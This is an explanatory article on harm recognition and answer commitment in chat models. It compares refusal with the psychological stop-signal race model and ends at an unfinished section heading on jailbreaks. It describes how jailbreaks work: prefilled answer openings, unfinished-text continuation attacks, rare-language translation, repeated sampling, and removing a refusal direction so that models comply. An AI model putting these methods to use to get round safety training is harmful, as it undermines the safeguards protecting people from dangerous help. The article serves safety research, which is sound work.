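# When language models recognise a harmful request and when their answer commits them to it

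## How does a chat model come to refuse, and what do recognition and commitment mean?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model that its developer has trained to hold a conversation, in which a person types requests and the model writes replies. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or committing fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round this training. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models whose internals anyone can download. The models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time to plain hazardous prompts and 18.65% of the time to jailbroken versions of those prompts.

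A jailbreak can work because the model fails to recognise that the request is harmful, or because it recognises the harm but the first words of its answer make the rest likely. A fix for one of these failures may do nothing for the other. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure when a model recognises harm and when its answer becomes hard to reverse. (The race model of human action in psychology has a similar structure, in which one process produces an action while another runs against it to cancel the action.) Both measurements depend on how a model writes text.

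### How a model writes a reply

Suppose a user types "List three health benefits of yoga." The software cuts this text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It then wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that open and close the user's turn and open the model's turn. The markers after the request are the same for every request, and they are the last tokens the model processes before it starts to answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the origins of refusal at these positions.

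The markers can affect how accurately a model answers. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) gave two models the same background paragraphs with and without the template. Without the template, accuracy on a question-answering test was 6.0 percentage points lower for one model and 5.5 lower for the other. Pustovit's best explanation is that the markers act as mode switches.

Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and this list passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step roughly like this, where *h* is the list and *ℓ* the number of the layer:

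*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information already at that one token. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the yoga request, these might be 50% for "Yoga", 20% for "Here" and 1% for "I" (invented figures). The software then picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities.

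That token joins the text, and the model runs again to produce probabilities for the next one. This is autoregressive generation. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

In this scheme, a refusal is an ordinary answer whose first tokens happen to be those of an apology.

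### Two clocks

In a chat model, "early" and "late" can refer to depth, the number of layers a token has passed through, or to position, the number of tokens already written. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and runs through all of them to produce each new token of its answer. A finding that something happens "early" may refer to layer 10 at the last token of the prompt or to the fifth word of the answer, and the two have no common unit.

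Information flows only forward along the position clock, because a rule built into attention, the causal mask, lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. So the activations for the word "yoga" in the request are the same whether the reply is a list, a refusal or a poem. Pustovit proves this in two steps. At the bottom of the stack, a token's numbers depend only on which token it is and where it stands, so later text cannot affect them. Each layer then computes new numbers for a token using only the old numbers for that token and the ones before it, so if later text has not affected those, it cannot affect the new ones either. Pustovit also tested this on two models, which answered 700 questions in total, once from stored activations of the background text and once with everything processed together. The two sets of answers never differed.

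This means that nothing in the answer can erase what a model has computed about a request by the end of the prompt. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, points out that when an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, the prompt-side state is bit-for-bit identical to what it would be without that opening. We therefore learn nothing about the attack from finding a strong harm signal there after it succeeds, because the same signal would be there without the attack.

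The influence of that state can change as the answer grows. At each new step, attention spreads a fixed total of weight over all the tokens so far, and the answer's own tokens make up a growing share of them. Each written token is input to every later step, and ordinary generation cannot delete it. If the reply to the yoga question opens with a few words of French, the rest will probably be in French too, even though the request was in English and its activations have not changed.

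### How training produces refusals

Before any safety training, a developer trains a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, so the model continues whatever text it receives. Two more stages usually turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which show a harmful request followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score that reflects how people would rate it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

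The refusals this process produces usually begin with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma 7B began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this concentration on the opening to both stages of training. People who write example conversations have no natural reason to write one in which the assistant starts to help with a crime and then stops. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with an apology almost never begins a harmful answer, so there is almost nothing to correct later in the answer. Neither stage therefore gives the model much practice at stopping partway through. This argument concerns standard training as of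 2024, and developers can deliberately add the missing examples.

### Recognition and commitment

Harm recognition means an internal state from which an observer can tell that the request, or the text so far, is harmful. Researchers usually detect it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In a typical procedure, Kwon recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, for harmful requests and for ordinary instructions, and fitted a classifier that turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The yoga request should score near 0. Recognition in this sense does not imply awareness, and the state may or may not affect the answer. Recognising harm and carrying out a refusal may even be separate steps inside the model, and Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their tests in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*.

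Commitment is the degree to which the tokens already in the answer make a later refusal unlikely. Write *R*(*k*) for the probability that the model still refuses request *x* once the first *k* tokens of a compliant answer are in place:

*R*(*k*) = P(refusal | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ)

The lower *R*(*k*), the stronger the commitment. To estimate it, researchers use a prefill, which is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's answer for it to continue. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage in which a model processes its prompt, as *DropKV* (2026) does, but that sense is unrelated to jailbreaks.) Qi and colleagues prefilled the first *k* tokens of harmful answers, let the model continue, and counted the harmful results for each *k*. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead plots the share of refusals, for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. A plot of the share of refusals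 against prefill length is a refusal-depth curve.

The planted text in Qi and colleagues' test came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the curve describes how a model continues another model's text, which it might never have written itself. The curve is also an average over requests. A refusal rate of 50% at some depth could mean that the model refuses each request half the time, or that it always refuses half of the requests and never refuses the rest.

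Researchers can also let the model write freely and record where a refusal begins. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) defines refusal distance as the number of tokens before the refusal, so an immediate refusal has a distance of zero. The measure suits the continuation jailbreaks the paper studies, in which the input leaves a harmful text unfinished and the model tends to complete it.

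Prefills and continuation jailbreaks both exploit a model's tendency to continue text that has already been started. A prefill goes into the model's turn and leaves the request and its activations unchanged. The attacker needs control over that turn, which anyone running an open model has and some commercial services have offered. A continuation jailbreak typically alters the user's message, so any user can send one. It also changes the activations from the altered point onwards. Recognition at the end of the prompt may therefore change, which it can't with a prefill, and has to be measured again.

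### Counting refusals and successes

Suppose testers send a model 50 harmful requests. It refuses 30, gives a usable harmful answer to 12, and gives a useless answer to the other 8. The refusal rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The attack success rate, the share of requests that get a usable harmful answer, is 12 out of 50, or 24%. A tester who searches for stock apologies and counts every other response as a success would count 20 successes and report 40%.

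Real evaluations can have much larger errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated 50 requests into languages that are rare in training data and tried them on three models. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted only 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

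Because sampling is random, repeated attempts also raise the chance of a harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues' stricter judge found no harmful answer from Llama 2 in a baseline test of 50 plain requests. When Llama 2 answered each request 100 times, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests, though some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic.

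Probes need another measure because they produce a score rather than a yes or no. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kwon's probe reached 0.996 on one small model. AUC depends only on how the requests are ranked, so a probe that gave every harmful request 0.3 and every harmless one 0.2 would have a perfect AUC but flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

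### What probes, steering and patching can show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, *Probing Classifiers*, names the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harm, such as violent vocabulary.

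In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They took a probe for the truth of factual statements and broke the activations of one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, into thousands of component features. Removing sets of features that weighed heavily in both the probe and the model's own true-or-false answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The result covers one model and one task, but it shows that a feature's weight in a probe is not enough to establish that the feature causes the model's answer.

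Probes can also miss a signal that the model uses, so a weak probe result is poor evidence that the signal is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a case in a vision model that counts objects. At some places in the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet swapping the activations changed the model's answer.

To show that a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add the direction to the activations or remove it, and see how the model's answer changes. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added the difference to Gemma 7B's activations while it answered a question about the physical benefits of yoga. The model, which had previously listed benefits, now refused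 and said that yoga can be dangerous. Removing such a direction led models to comply with harmful requests. Both effects held across 13 chat models.

So the direction can cause refusals, but it is less clear whether the steered model had come to register yoga as harmful, whatever its reply said. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along a refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Barez and colleagues add that steering may disturb several features at once, or work through a route the model does not normally take. Removal can leave some of the information behind or damage related properties, as *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes. If behaviour does not change after removal, a duplicate of the signal elsewhere may be maintaining it.

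Patching replaces activations with ones from a different run of the same model. Deng and colleagues use a clean run, in which the model refuses, and a corrupted run, in which it complies. They copy the output of a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. This can locate a component that matters, but the result depends on the choice of layer and position, and an activation may change the output simply because it comes from a different run.

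Kwon ran into this. With a prefill in place, Kwon overwrote the activations at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests, and refusals returned in 100% of cases. They also returned in 100% of cases when Kwon used the average for harmless requests, so the first result didn't show that restoring a missing harm signal had brought back the refusals. The patch had disrupted the model's continuation of the prefilled text, and any activation from the end of a prompt would have done the same.

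## How does the race model explain why people sometimes fail to stop?

A person can notice a signal to stop, try to obey it and still carry out the action. Psychologists usually explain this with the race model, in which stopping takes time and the action may finish first. A chat model that recognises harm and complies anyway might be failing in a similar way.

### The stop-signal task

The evidence for the race model comes mostly from one laboratory task. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which a participant presses a left key when an arrow points left and a right key when it points right. On about a quarter of the trials, a stop signal, such as a cross, appears shortly after the arrow, and the participant must try not to press. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is called the stop-signal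 delay.

People nearly always stop successfully when the delay is very short and rarely do when it is long. Many experiments therefore adjust the delay as they go, adding 50 ms after each successful stop and subtracting 50 ms after each failure, until the participant fails about half the time. Experimenters also tell participants not to wait for the stop signal. Someone who holds back on every trial will stop more often, but their ordinary responses will no longer show how fast they would act if they weren't expecting a stop signal.

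A computer can time the keypress when someone fails to stop, but a successful stop produces no keypress to time. Researchers therefore have to use a model to estimate how long stopping takes, which is called the stop-signal reaction time (the "stop time" for short).

### The race and the inhibition function

Logan and Cowan set out the standard model in 1984. The arrow starts a go process, which ends in a keypress, and the stop signal starts a stop process, which cancels the keypress. Call their durations *T*go and *T*stop, and call the delay *d*. The stop process starts *d* later than the go process, so the response escapes when

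*T*go < *d* + *T*stop

Suppose the stop time is always 200 ms. With a delay of 100 ms, the stop process finishes 300 ms after the arrow, and any keypress due before then escapes. If half of a person's ordinary responses take less than 300 ms, half of the stops will fail. In general, if *F*go(*t*) is the share of ordinary responses faster than *t*, then

P(failed stop | *d*) = *F*go(*d* + *T*stop)

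The inhibition function plots the probability of failing to stop against the delay of the stop signal. If someone makes 20% of ordinary responses within 250 ms, 50% within 300 ms and 75% within 350 ms, and their stop process takes 200 ms, they will fail to stop 20% of the time at a delay of 50 ms, 50% at 100 ms and 75% at 150 ms. The stop process is equally fast at all three delays, so failures increase only because the go process has a longer head start.

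In reality stop times vary as well. The failure rate is then an average over the possible stop times *u*, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(failed stop | *d*) = ∫ *F*go(*d* + *u*) *f*stop(*u*) d*u*

If the same imaginary person's stop time is 150 ms on half of the trials and 250 ms on the other half, then at a delay of 100 ms they fail to stop on 20% of the trials with the shorter stop time and 75% of those with the longer one, for an average failure rate of 47.5%.

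### Working back to the stop time

Researchers know the failure rate and the ordinary response times, and they use the integration method to work backwards to the stop time. Suppose a participant has a median go time of 300 ms and fails to stop half the time when the stop signal comes after a delay of 100 ms. The failures must be the faster half of the responses, so the stop process finished at the median go time, 300 ms. It started at 100 ms, so it took 200 ms. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, state the general rule that, at a 50% failure rate, the delay plus the stop time equals the median go time.

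Other failure rates require a different point in the distribution. Verbruggen and colleagues give the example of 200 go trials and a failure rate of 45%. Since 45% of 200 is 90, the stop process finished at the time of the 90th fastest go response. Subtracting the average delay from that time gives the stop time. They advise against the calculation when the failure rate is below 25% or above 75%, because the estimates become unreliable.

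The method treats the stop time as constant, which *Stopping eyes and hands* describes as unlikely to be strictly true, but the error is often small. For the imaginary person whose stop time is either 150 or 250 ms, the true average is 200 ms, and the method would give about 196 ms if the go times between 250 and 300 ms are evenly spread.

Another method uses the whole inhibition function. A response escapes when *T*go − *T*stop is less than *d*, so the inhibition function is the cumulative distribution of that difference. The mean difference is the average go time minus the average stop time, so subtracting it from the average go time gives the average stop time. Logan and Irwin (2000), in *Don't look! Don't touch!*, applied this method to eight students who either pressed a key or moved their eyes in the direction of a pointer. Keypresses took an average of 364 ms to make and an estimated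 217 ms to stop. Eye movements took an average of 326 ms to make and an estimated 195 ms to stop.

Logan and Irwin also plotted all eight students' failure rates against the delay, and the points scattered widely. After an adjustment for each student's go and stop times, the points fell much closer to a single curve. Part of that improvement was automatic, because the stop times came from the centres of the same curves. Researchers have also applied the race model to hand squeezes, arm movements and typewriting. Logan and Irwin say it applies so widely because it is abstract and deals only with when the two processes finish. A good fit therefore tells us little about the mechanism behind those processes, and the same would be true for a language model.

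### Two kinds of independence

The standard model assumes that the go and stop processes are independent in two senses. The first, context independence, means that the go process takes the same range of times whether or not a stop signal appears. This assumption fails if hearing the stop tone slightly slows a participant's keypress. Researchers need it because they can't observe how long the go process would have taken on trials where the person stopped, so they use trials without a stop signal as a substitute.

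Stochastic independence means that the duration of the go process on any one trial does not help predict the duration of the stop process on that trial. A drowsy participant may be slow both to press and to stop on the same trials, which violates stochastic independence even if the stop signal never affects the keypress.

These assumptions lead to the testable prediction that responses people fail to stop should be faster than ordinary responses, because the stop process prevents only the slow ones. In the 300 ms example, every response that isn't stopped takes less than 300 ms. With a delay of 50 ms, the stop process finishes at 250 ms, so the responses that aren't stopped should be faster still.

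The race model predicts that failed stops are faster on average than ordinary responses, and that the difference is largest at short delays. *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. The researchers compared each failed stop with the ordinary trial just before it, so that gradual changes in a person's speed would not distort the result. At delays under 200 ms, failed stops were slower on average than ordinary responses. Short delays produce few failed stops, and the effect was statistically significant in only 6 of the 25 conditions taken separately, but it was significant across all of them together.

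Short delays are also common. In the experiments that adjusted the delay automatically, 53% of stop trials had a delay of 200 ms or less. Leaving out delays under 200 ms lowered the estimated stop time significantly in 24 of the 25 conditions. In one dataset, people seemed to stop faster when stop signals were more frequent, but only people with mostly short delays showed this effect.

The violations may not always occur. Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, cite a later study by Doekemeijer and colleagues that found none, and suggest that the complexity of the stopping task may affect whether they occur.

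The design of an experiment can cause the stop signal to cut short the information that the go process needs. In a large American study of child development, the stop signal replaced the arrow on the screen, so children saw the arrow for an average of 228 ms on stop trials and 569 ms on ordinary ones. Bissett, Hagen and colleagues (2021), in *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data*, found that the children chose the correct key on 90% of ordinary responses but only 79% of failed stops. Failed stops were slower than ordinary responses for only 6.2% of the 8,464 children, so the usual check on response times would have missed the fault in most of them.

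### Rival explanations

Colonius and colleagues show that the slow failed stops are compatible with context independence, because the go and stop times may be correlated. Suppose the go process takes 300 ms and the stop process 180 ms on alert trials, and 340 ms and 280 ms on distracted trials. If the stop signal comes 100 ms after the go signal, the stop process finishes at 280 ms on an alert trial, in time to prevent the keypress. On a distracted trial it finishes at 380 ms, 40 ms too late. People therefore fail to stop only on the slow trials, even though the stop signal does not affect the go process.

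This requires rather special conditions. In the simulation by Colonius and colleagues, the correlation between the main components of the go and stop times is 0.9, and the stop component varies more than the go component. The violations shrink as the delay grows, as they do in the data. But response times alone aren't enough to determine whether the two processes are correlated or whether the stop signal changes the go process.

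Context independence is worth keeping if possible. Colonius and colleagues draw on Miller's argument, made about a related task, that if a second signal may change the go process in any way, a race can fit any set of response times and no experiment could refute it. A model that drops the assumption therefore has to specify how the stop signal changes the go process.

Schall (2013), in *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements*, describes an interactive race between a go unit and a stop unit, each of which builds up noisy activity. The eye moves if the go unit reaches a threshold. The stop unit prevents this by suppressing the go unit. The simulation matched behaviour and recordings from monkeys' brains only if the suppression came late and was strong. For most of the stop time the two units hardly affect each other, which is why their finishing times can look independent.

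The recordings came from single neurons in macaques. Schall sets out two requirements for a neuron that helps to control the eye movement. It must fire differently when the monkey makes the movement and when it withholds it, and the difference must appear before the stop time ends. In two brain areas that control gaze, neurons linked to movement met both requirements. In one of these areas, neurons that only responded to the visual stimulus did not. In a language model, a successful probe alone would not show that a signal meets these requirements.

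The interactive race could also produce slow failed stops if the suppression were sometimes weak. A weak stop process slows the keypress without preventing it, and has longer to do so when it begins earlier. Bissett, Jones and colleagues reproduced the violations this way in simulations, though with parameters they picked by hand. If they are right, the stop signal affects the go process at every delay, even though the effect is visible only at short ones, so leaving out the short-delay trials would not solve the problem.

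Ma and Yu replace the race with a model in which a person decides at every moment whether to press now or wait. The person keeps updating estimates of which way the stimulus is pointing and how likely it is that this is a stop trial, and weighs the penalty for a wrong press against the penalty for delay. Stopping means choosing to wait until the time for responding has run out. A language model writes token by token, which is closer to this series of decisions than to a single race.

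If the go and stop processes are independent, a harder go task should leave the stop time unchanged, whereas Ma and Yu's model predicts that the stop time will change. Ma and Yu tested this with 20 people who judged the direction of moving dots, some much harder to judge than others, and lost points for errors and delay. In the abstract, they report that harder dots led to slower responses, fewer failed stops and shorter stop times, as their model predicted, but in the introduction they describe the predicted stop times as longer. A change in either direction would count against independence, but because of this inconsistency the result is weak evidence for which way the stop time changes.

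### When the stop process never starts

A race model assumes that every stop signal starts a stop process. Sometimes it may not, for instance because the person's attention has lapsed, and psychologists call this a trigger failure. If trigger failures happen on a share *q* of stop trials, and the stop time is otherwise constant, the inhibition function becomes

P(failed stop | *d*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *F*go(*d* + *T*stop)

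Because of trigger failures, the curve never falls below *q*, the share of trials on which the person fails to stop however early the signal comes. Verbruggen and colleagues report that people sometimes respond even when the arrow and the stop signal appear together, and they suggest adding such trials to an experiment to measure how often this happens.

Ignoring trigger failures makes the stop process look slower than it is. If the stop process fails to start on 10% of trials for the person with a 200 ms stop time, the failure rate at a delay of 100 ms rises from 50% to 55%. The integration method then uses the time by which 55% of ordinary responses have occurred, which is about 310 ms. Subtracting the delay gives a stop time of 210 ms, although the stop process still takes 200 ms when it starts.

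All-or-nothing trigger failures can't explain the slow failed stops at short delays, because the response should be as fast as an ordinary one if the stop process never starts. Bissett, Jones and colleagues suggest that the stop process may also start partially. They credit a reviewer with another proposal, that a lapse of attention slows both the go and stop processes.

### What the stop time contains

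Even when the stop process starts properly, the estimated stop time includes the time the eye takes to pass on the signal and the muscles take to respond to a command, as well as the time taken to inhibit the action. Statham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Non-decision time* that these sensory and motor delays make up a substantial part of the stop time, and that researchers have often mistaken differences in them for differences in self-control. In one dataset, alcohol lengthened the delays by about as much as it lengthened the stop time, so a drunk participant might be slower to see and press but no worse at inhibiting.

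The size of the effect depends on the kind of movement. In published reviews of the preprint, the referees accepted that stop times include such delays, but one questioned how Statham and colleagues had presented the evidence. The headline correlations, with 80% to 85% shared variation, pooled hand and eye movements, whose sensory and motor delays differ by about 130 ms. Within each kind of movement, differences in these delays accounted for 40% of the variation between people in stop times for hand movements and only 7% for eye movements.

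Another referee pointed out that Logan and Cowan's 1984 definition of the stop time already included these delays. Statham and colleagues agreed, but replied that their new claim was about differences in stop time between people and between conditions, which later researchers had widely read as differences in inhibition. The same difficulty would arise with a language model, because a late refusal could mean either that the model took many tokens to recognise the harm, or that it recognised the harm at once and took many tokens to switch to refusing.

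### Stopping partway through typing or speech

A keypress is over almost at once, so each stop trial ends in success or failure. Typing and speech, like text generation, go on for longer, and a person can stop partway through, so the useful measure is how much they type or say after the stop signal.

In typing, each keystroke is a separate response with its own race. A typist who strikes a key every 150 ms and needs 250 ms to stop will type one or two more letters after the signal. If the stop time is constant, this is true however much the typist has already typed, because earlier keystrokes don't give the next one a head start. If a language model became committed to its answer, by contrast, a refusal would become less likely as the answer grew. Logan studied typewriting with stop signals in 1982, and Logan and Irwin list it among the actions the race model describes well.

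Speakers in ordinary conversation get no outside signal to stop, so they have to notice for themselves that something is wrong in what they are saying. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, collected 959 corrections that 53 Dutch speakers made while describing patterns of coloured dots. In one, the speaker said "left" instead of "pink", carried on for three more syllables, broke off with an "uh" and started the phrase again. Levelt measures such delays in syllables, much as refusal distance is measured in tokens.

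Levelt's main finding was that speakers break off promptly once they detect the trouble, except that they tend to finish a word if it is correct. So people can interrupt a sentence almost anywhere, though less readily in the middle of a word.

Levelt also found that speakers detect trouble better towards the end of a phrase. Someone who stops there may have noticed the error early and been unable to stop, or may have noticed it only then. The position of the stop does not show which. The same ambiguity arises when a chat model finishes a harmful sentence before refusing.

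Levelt argues that speakers notice errors by applying their ordinary language comprehension to their own speech, both aloud and in the "inner speech" that precedes it, so they can catch some errors before saying them. The corpus contains only errors that speakers corrected, so it shows when people stop but not how often they fail to. Refusal distance has the same limitation because it exists only for answers that contain a refusal.

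### Points of no return

Some versions of the race model add a stage that no signal can interrupt. *Looking before you leap*, which presents a theory of how motivation affects stopping, divides a response into an early part that a person can still cancel and a later "ballistic" part that runs to completion. The boundary between them is the point of no return. In this theory, a person fails to stop when the stop process finishes after this point, even if the finger has not yet moved.

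Experiments on self-initiated movements have tried to locate the point after which a signal comes too late to prevent the movement. *Probing for Intentions* gives two estimates, from different research groups, of about 130 ms and about 200 ms before the movement begins. These figures can be explained without a ballistic stage. If stopping takes 200 ms, a signal that comes 150 ms before a movement will be too late, even if the person could in principle cancel the movement at any moment.

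There is also evidence against a ballistic stage in some movements. De Jong, Coles and colleagues (1990, *In search of the point of no return*) recorded the brain activity, muscle activity and movements of six people during a stopping task, and found that the participants could interrupt their responses at any time. Similarly, Schall describes people stopping a small head movement they had already begun. The opposing neck muscles fired in a burst at about the stop time, like a brake. People may therefore still be able to cut an action short when it is too late to prevent it from starting.

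*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which describes the experiment behind the 200 ms estimate, notes that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial and that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed. The estimates are averages, like a refusal-depth curve, and a smooth average can hide an abrupt point of no return that differs from case to case.

A person may also stop an action without stopping the thinking behind it. *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands* reviews experiments in which Logan asked people to judge whether a word belonged to a category or rhymed with another word, and sometimes signalled them not to press the key that gave their answer. Later memory tests indicated that they had completed the judgement even when they stopped the keypress. So one level of an activity can pass a point of no return while another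 can still be interrupted, as when Levelt's speakers finished the word but abandoned the sentence.

### Two candidate stop signals in a language model

To apply the race model to a chat model, we have to decide what counts as the stop signal. One candidate is the harmful request itself. If a user openly asks a chat model for help with fraud, the request is complete before it writes its first token, so the stop signal is present when the answer begins and the delay is zero.

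The closest human experiment is the go/no-go task, in which people respond to one stimulus, such as an O, and withhold the response to another, such as an X. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, note that the race model can also describe this task, with the X starting the stop process. But deciding not to act may differ from cancelling an action. *Competing basal ganglia pathways determine the difference between stopping and deciding not to go* proposes that people who decide in advance not to act never build up enough drive to start the action, so they have nothing to cancel. A model's immediate refusal may be this kind of decision.

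The other candidate for the stop signal is harmful content in the answer. A user might ask an innocent-looking question whose answer turns harmful only after 40 tokens. The signal then appears while the answer is under way, as in the stop-signal task, and the model has to detect it in its own output, as Levelt's speakers do.

The measured length of a stop depends on what we count as the stop signal. Suppose a model's refusal distance is 52 tokens. If the request was the signal, the stop took 52 tokens, but if the signal was harmful content that appeared 40 tokens into the answer, the stop took 12.

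Prefilling gives the go process a head start, much as a long stop-signal delay does. But the harmful request comes before the prefilled tokens, so the head start is not a delay between the request and the answer.

The table lists possible correspondences between the race model and refusal in language models. These are an analogy to test, since nobody appears to have fitted the race model to refusal data. Time in the right-hand column is measured in tokens.

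| Race model | Stop-signal task | Possible counterpart in a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Go signal | The arrow | The request and the marker that opens the model's turn |
| Go process | Preparing and making the keypress | Producing a compliant answer |
| Stop signal | The cross or tone | The harmful request, or harmful content in the answer |
| Stop process | Cancelling the keypress | Turning harm recognition into a refusal |
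| Stop-signal delay | Time from arrow to stop signal | Zero for the request; for harmful content, the number of answer tokens before it appears. Prefill length is a stand-in for the head start |
| Stop-signal reaction time | Estimated time to cancel the keypress | Tokens from the stop signal to the start of the refusal |
| Inhibition function | Share of failed stops at each delay | The refusal-depth curve turned upside down, 1 − *R*(*k*) |
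| Trigger failure | The stop process never starts | The model does not recognise the harm, or recognises it without starting to refuse |
| Point of no return | The moment after which no signal can prevent the keypress | A depth beyond which *R*(*k*) stays close to zero |
| Context independence | The stop signal does not change the go process | Harm recognition does not change how the compliant answer develops before a refusal |
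| Stochastic independence | Go and stop times are unrelated on a given trial | For a given request, how readily the model complies is unrelated to how quickly it can refuse |

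## When does a model register that a request is harmful?

If a harmful request acts as a stop signal, the stop process could start before the model writes its first token, provided the model has registered the harm by then. Researchers have looked for harm recognition by comparing token positions (the end of the request, the template tokens after it and the answer itself) and by comparing layers at the same token.

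### The end of the request and the template tokens

After Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024, other researchers often assumed that it also measured how harmful a request was.

Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They had noticed that deleting the template tokens after a harmful request made chat models much less likely to refuse it, which is puzzling because those tokens carry no information about harm.

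Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes harm and refusal hard to separate in ordinary examples. So they used the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for these mistakes were more like the cluster for refused harmful requests or the cluster for answered harmless ones.

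When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request tended to resemble those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, they tended to resemble those for harmless requests it had answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. For example, if a model refuses a harmless programming question about how to kill a Python process, its activations should resemble those for harmless requests at the end of the question and those for refused requests a few tokens later.

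The activations reflect the request's harmfulness first and the coming refusal slightly later, both before the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues also looked at neighbouring positions, but the activations grouped requests by harmfulness only at the last token of the request.

### A test that separates harmfulness from refusal

The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 and move apart in layers 20 to 28.

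Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. They described what the user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Registering harm should now produce an agreeable word, while a push towards refusing should produce a negative one. Their conference slides give these examples:

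| Request | Steering | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Towards refusal | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Make a bomb | Towards refusal | No |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests but answer "Certainly" in this test. A push towards apologetic or negative words would not do both, so the direction probably changes how harmful the request seems to the model. The refusal direction makes the model answer "No" even for the bomb request, which would be strange if that direction made the request seem more harmful.

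The test gives less clear evidence of what the refusal direction represents. In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that they had counted "No" answers as refusals in this test, and suggested that the direction may produce refusal wording without any deeper decision to decline.

The test also gave mixed results when another researcher applied it to other models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered Qwen2.5-14B along a harm direction and reversed 33% of its replies. The same method at first reversed 23% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but the harm direction reversed none in a repeat test that also steered along a random direction of the same size for comparison.

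### Jailbreaks can weaken either signal

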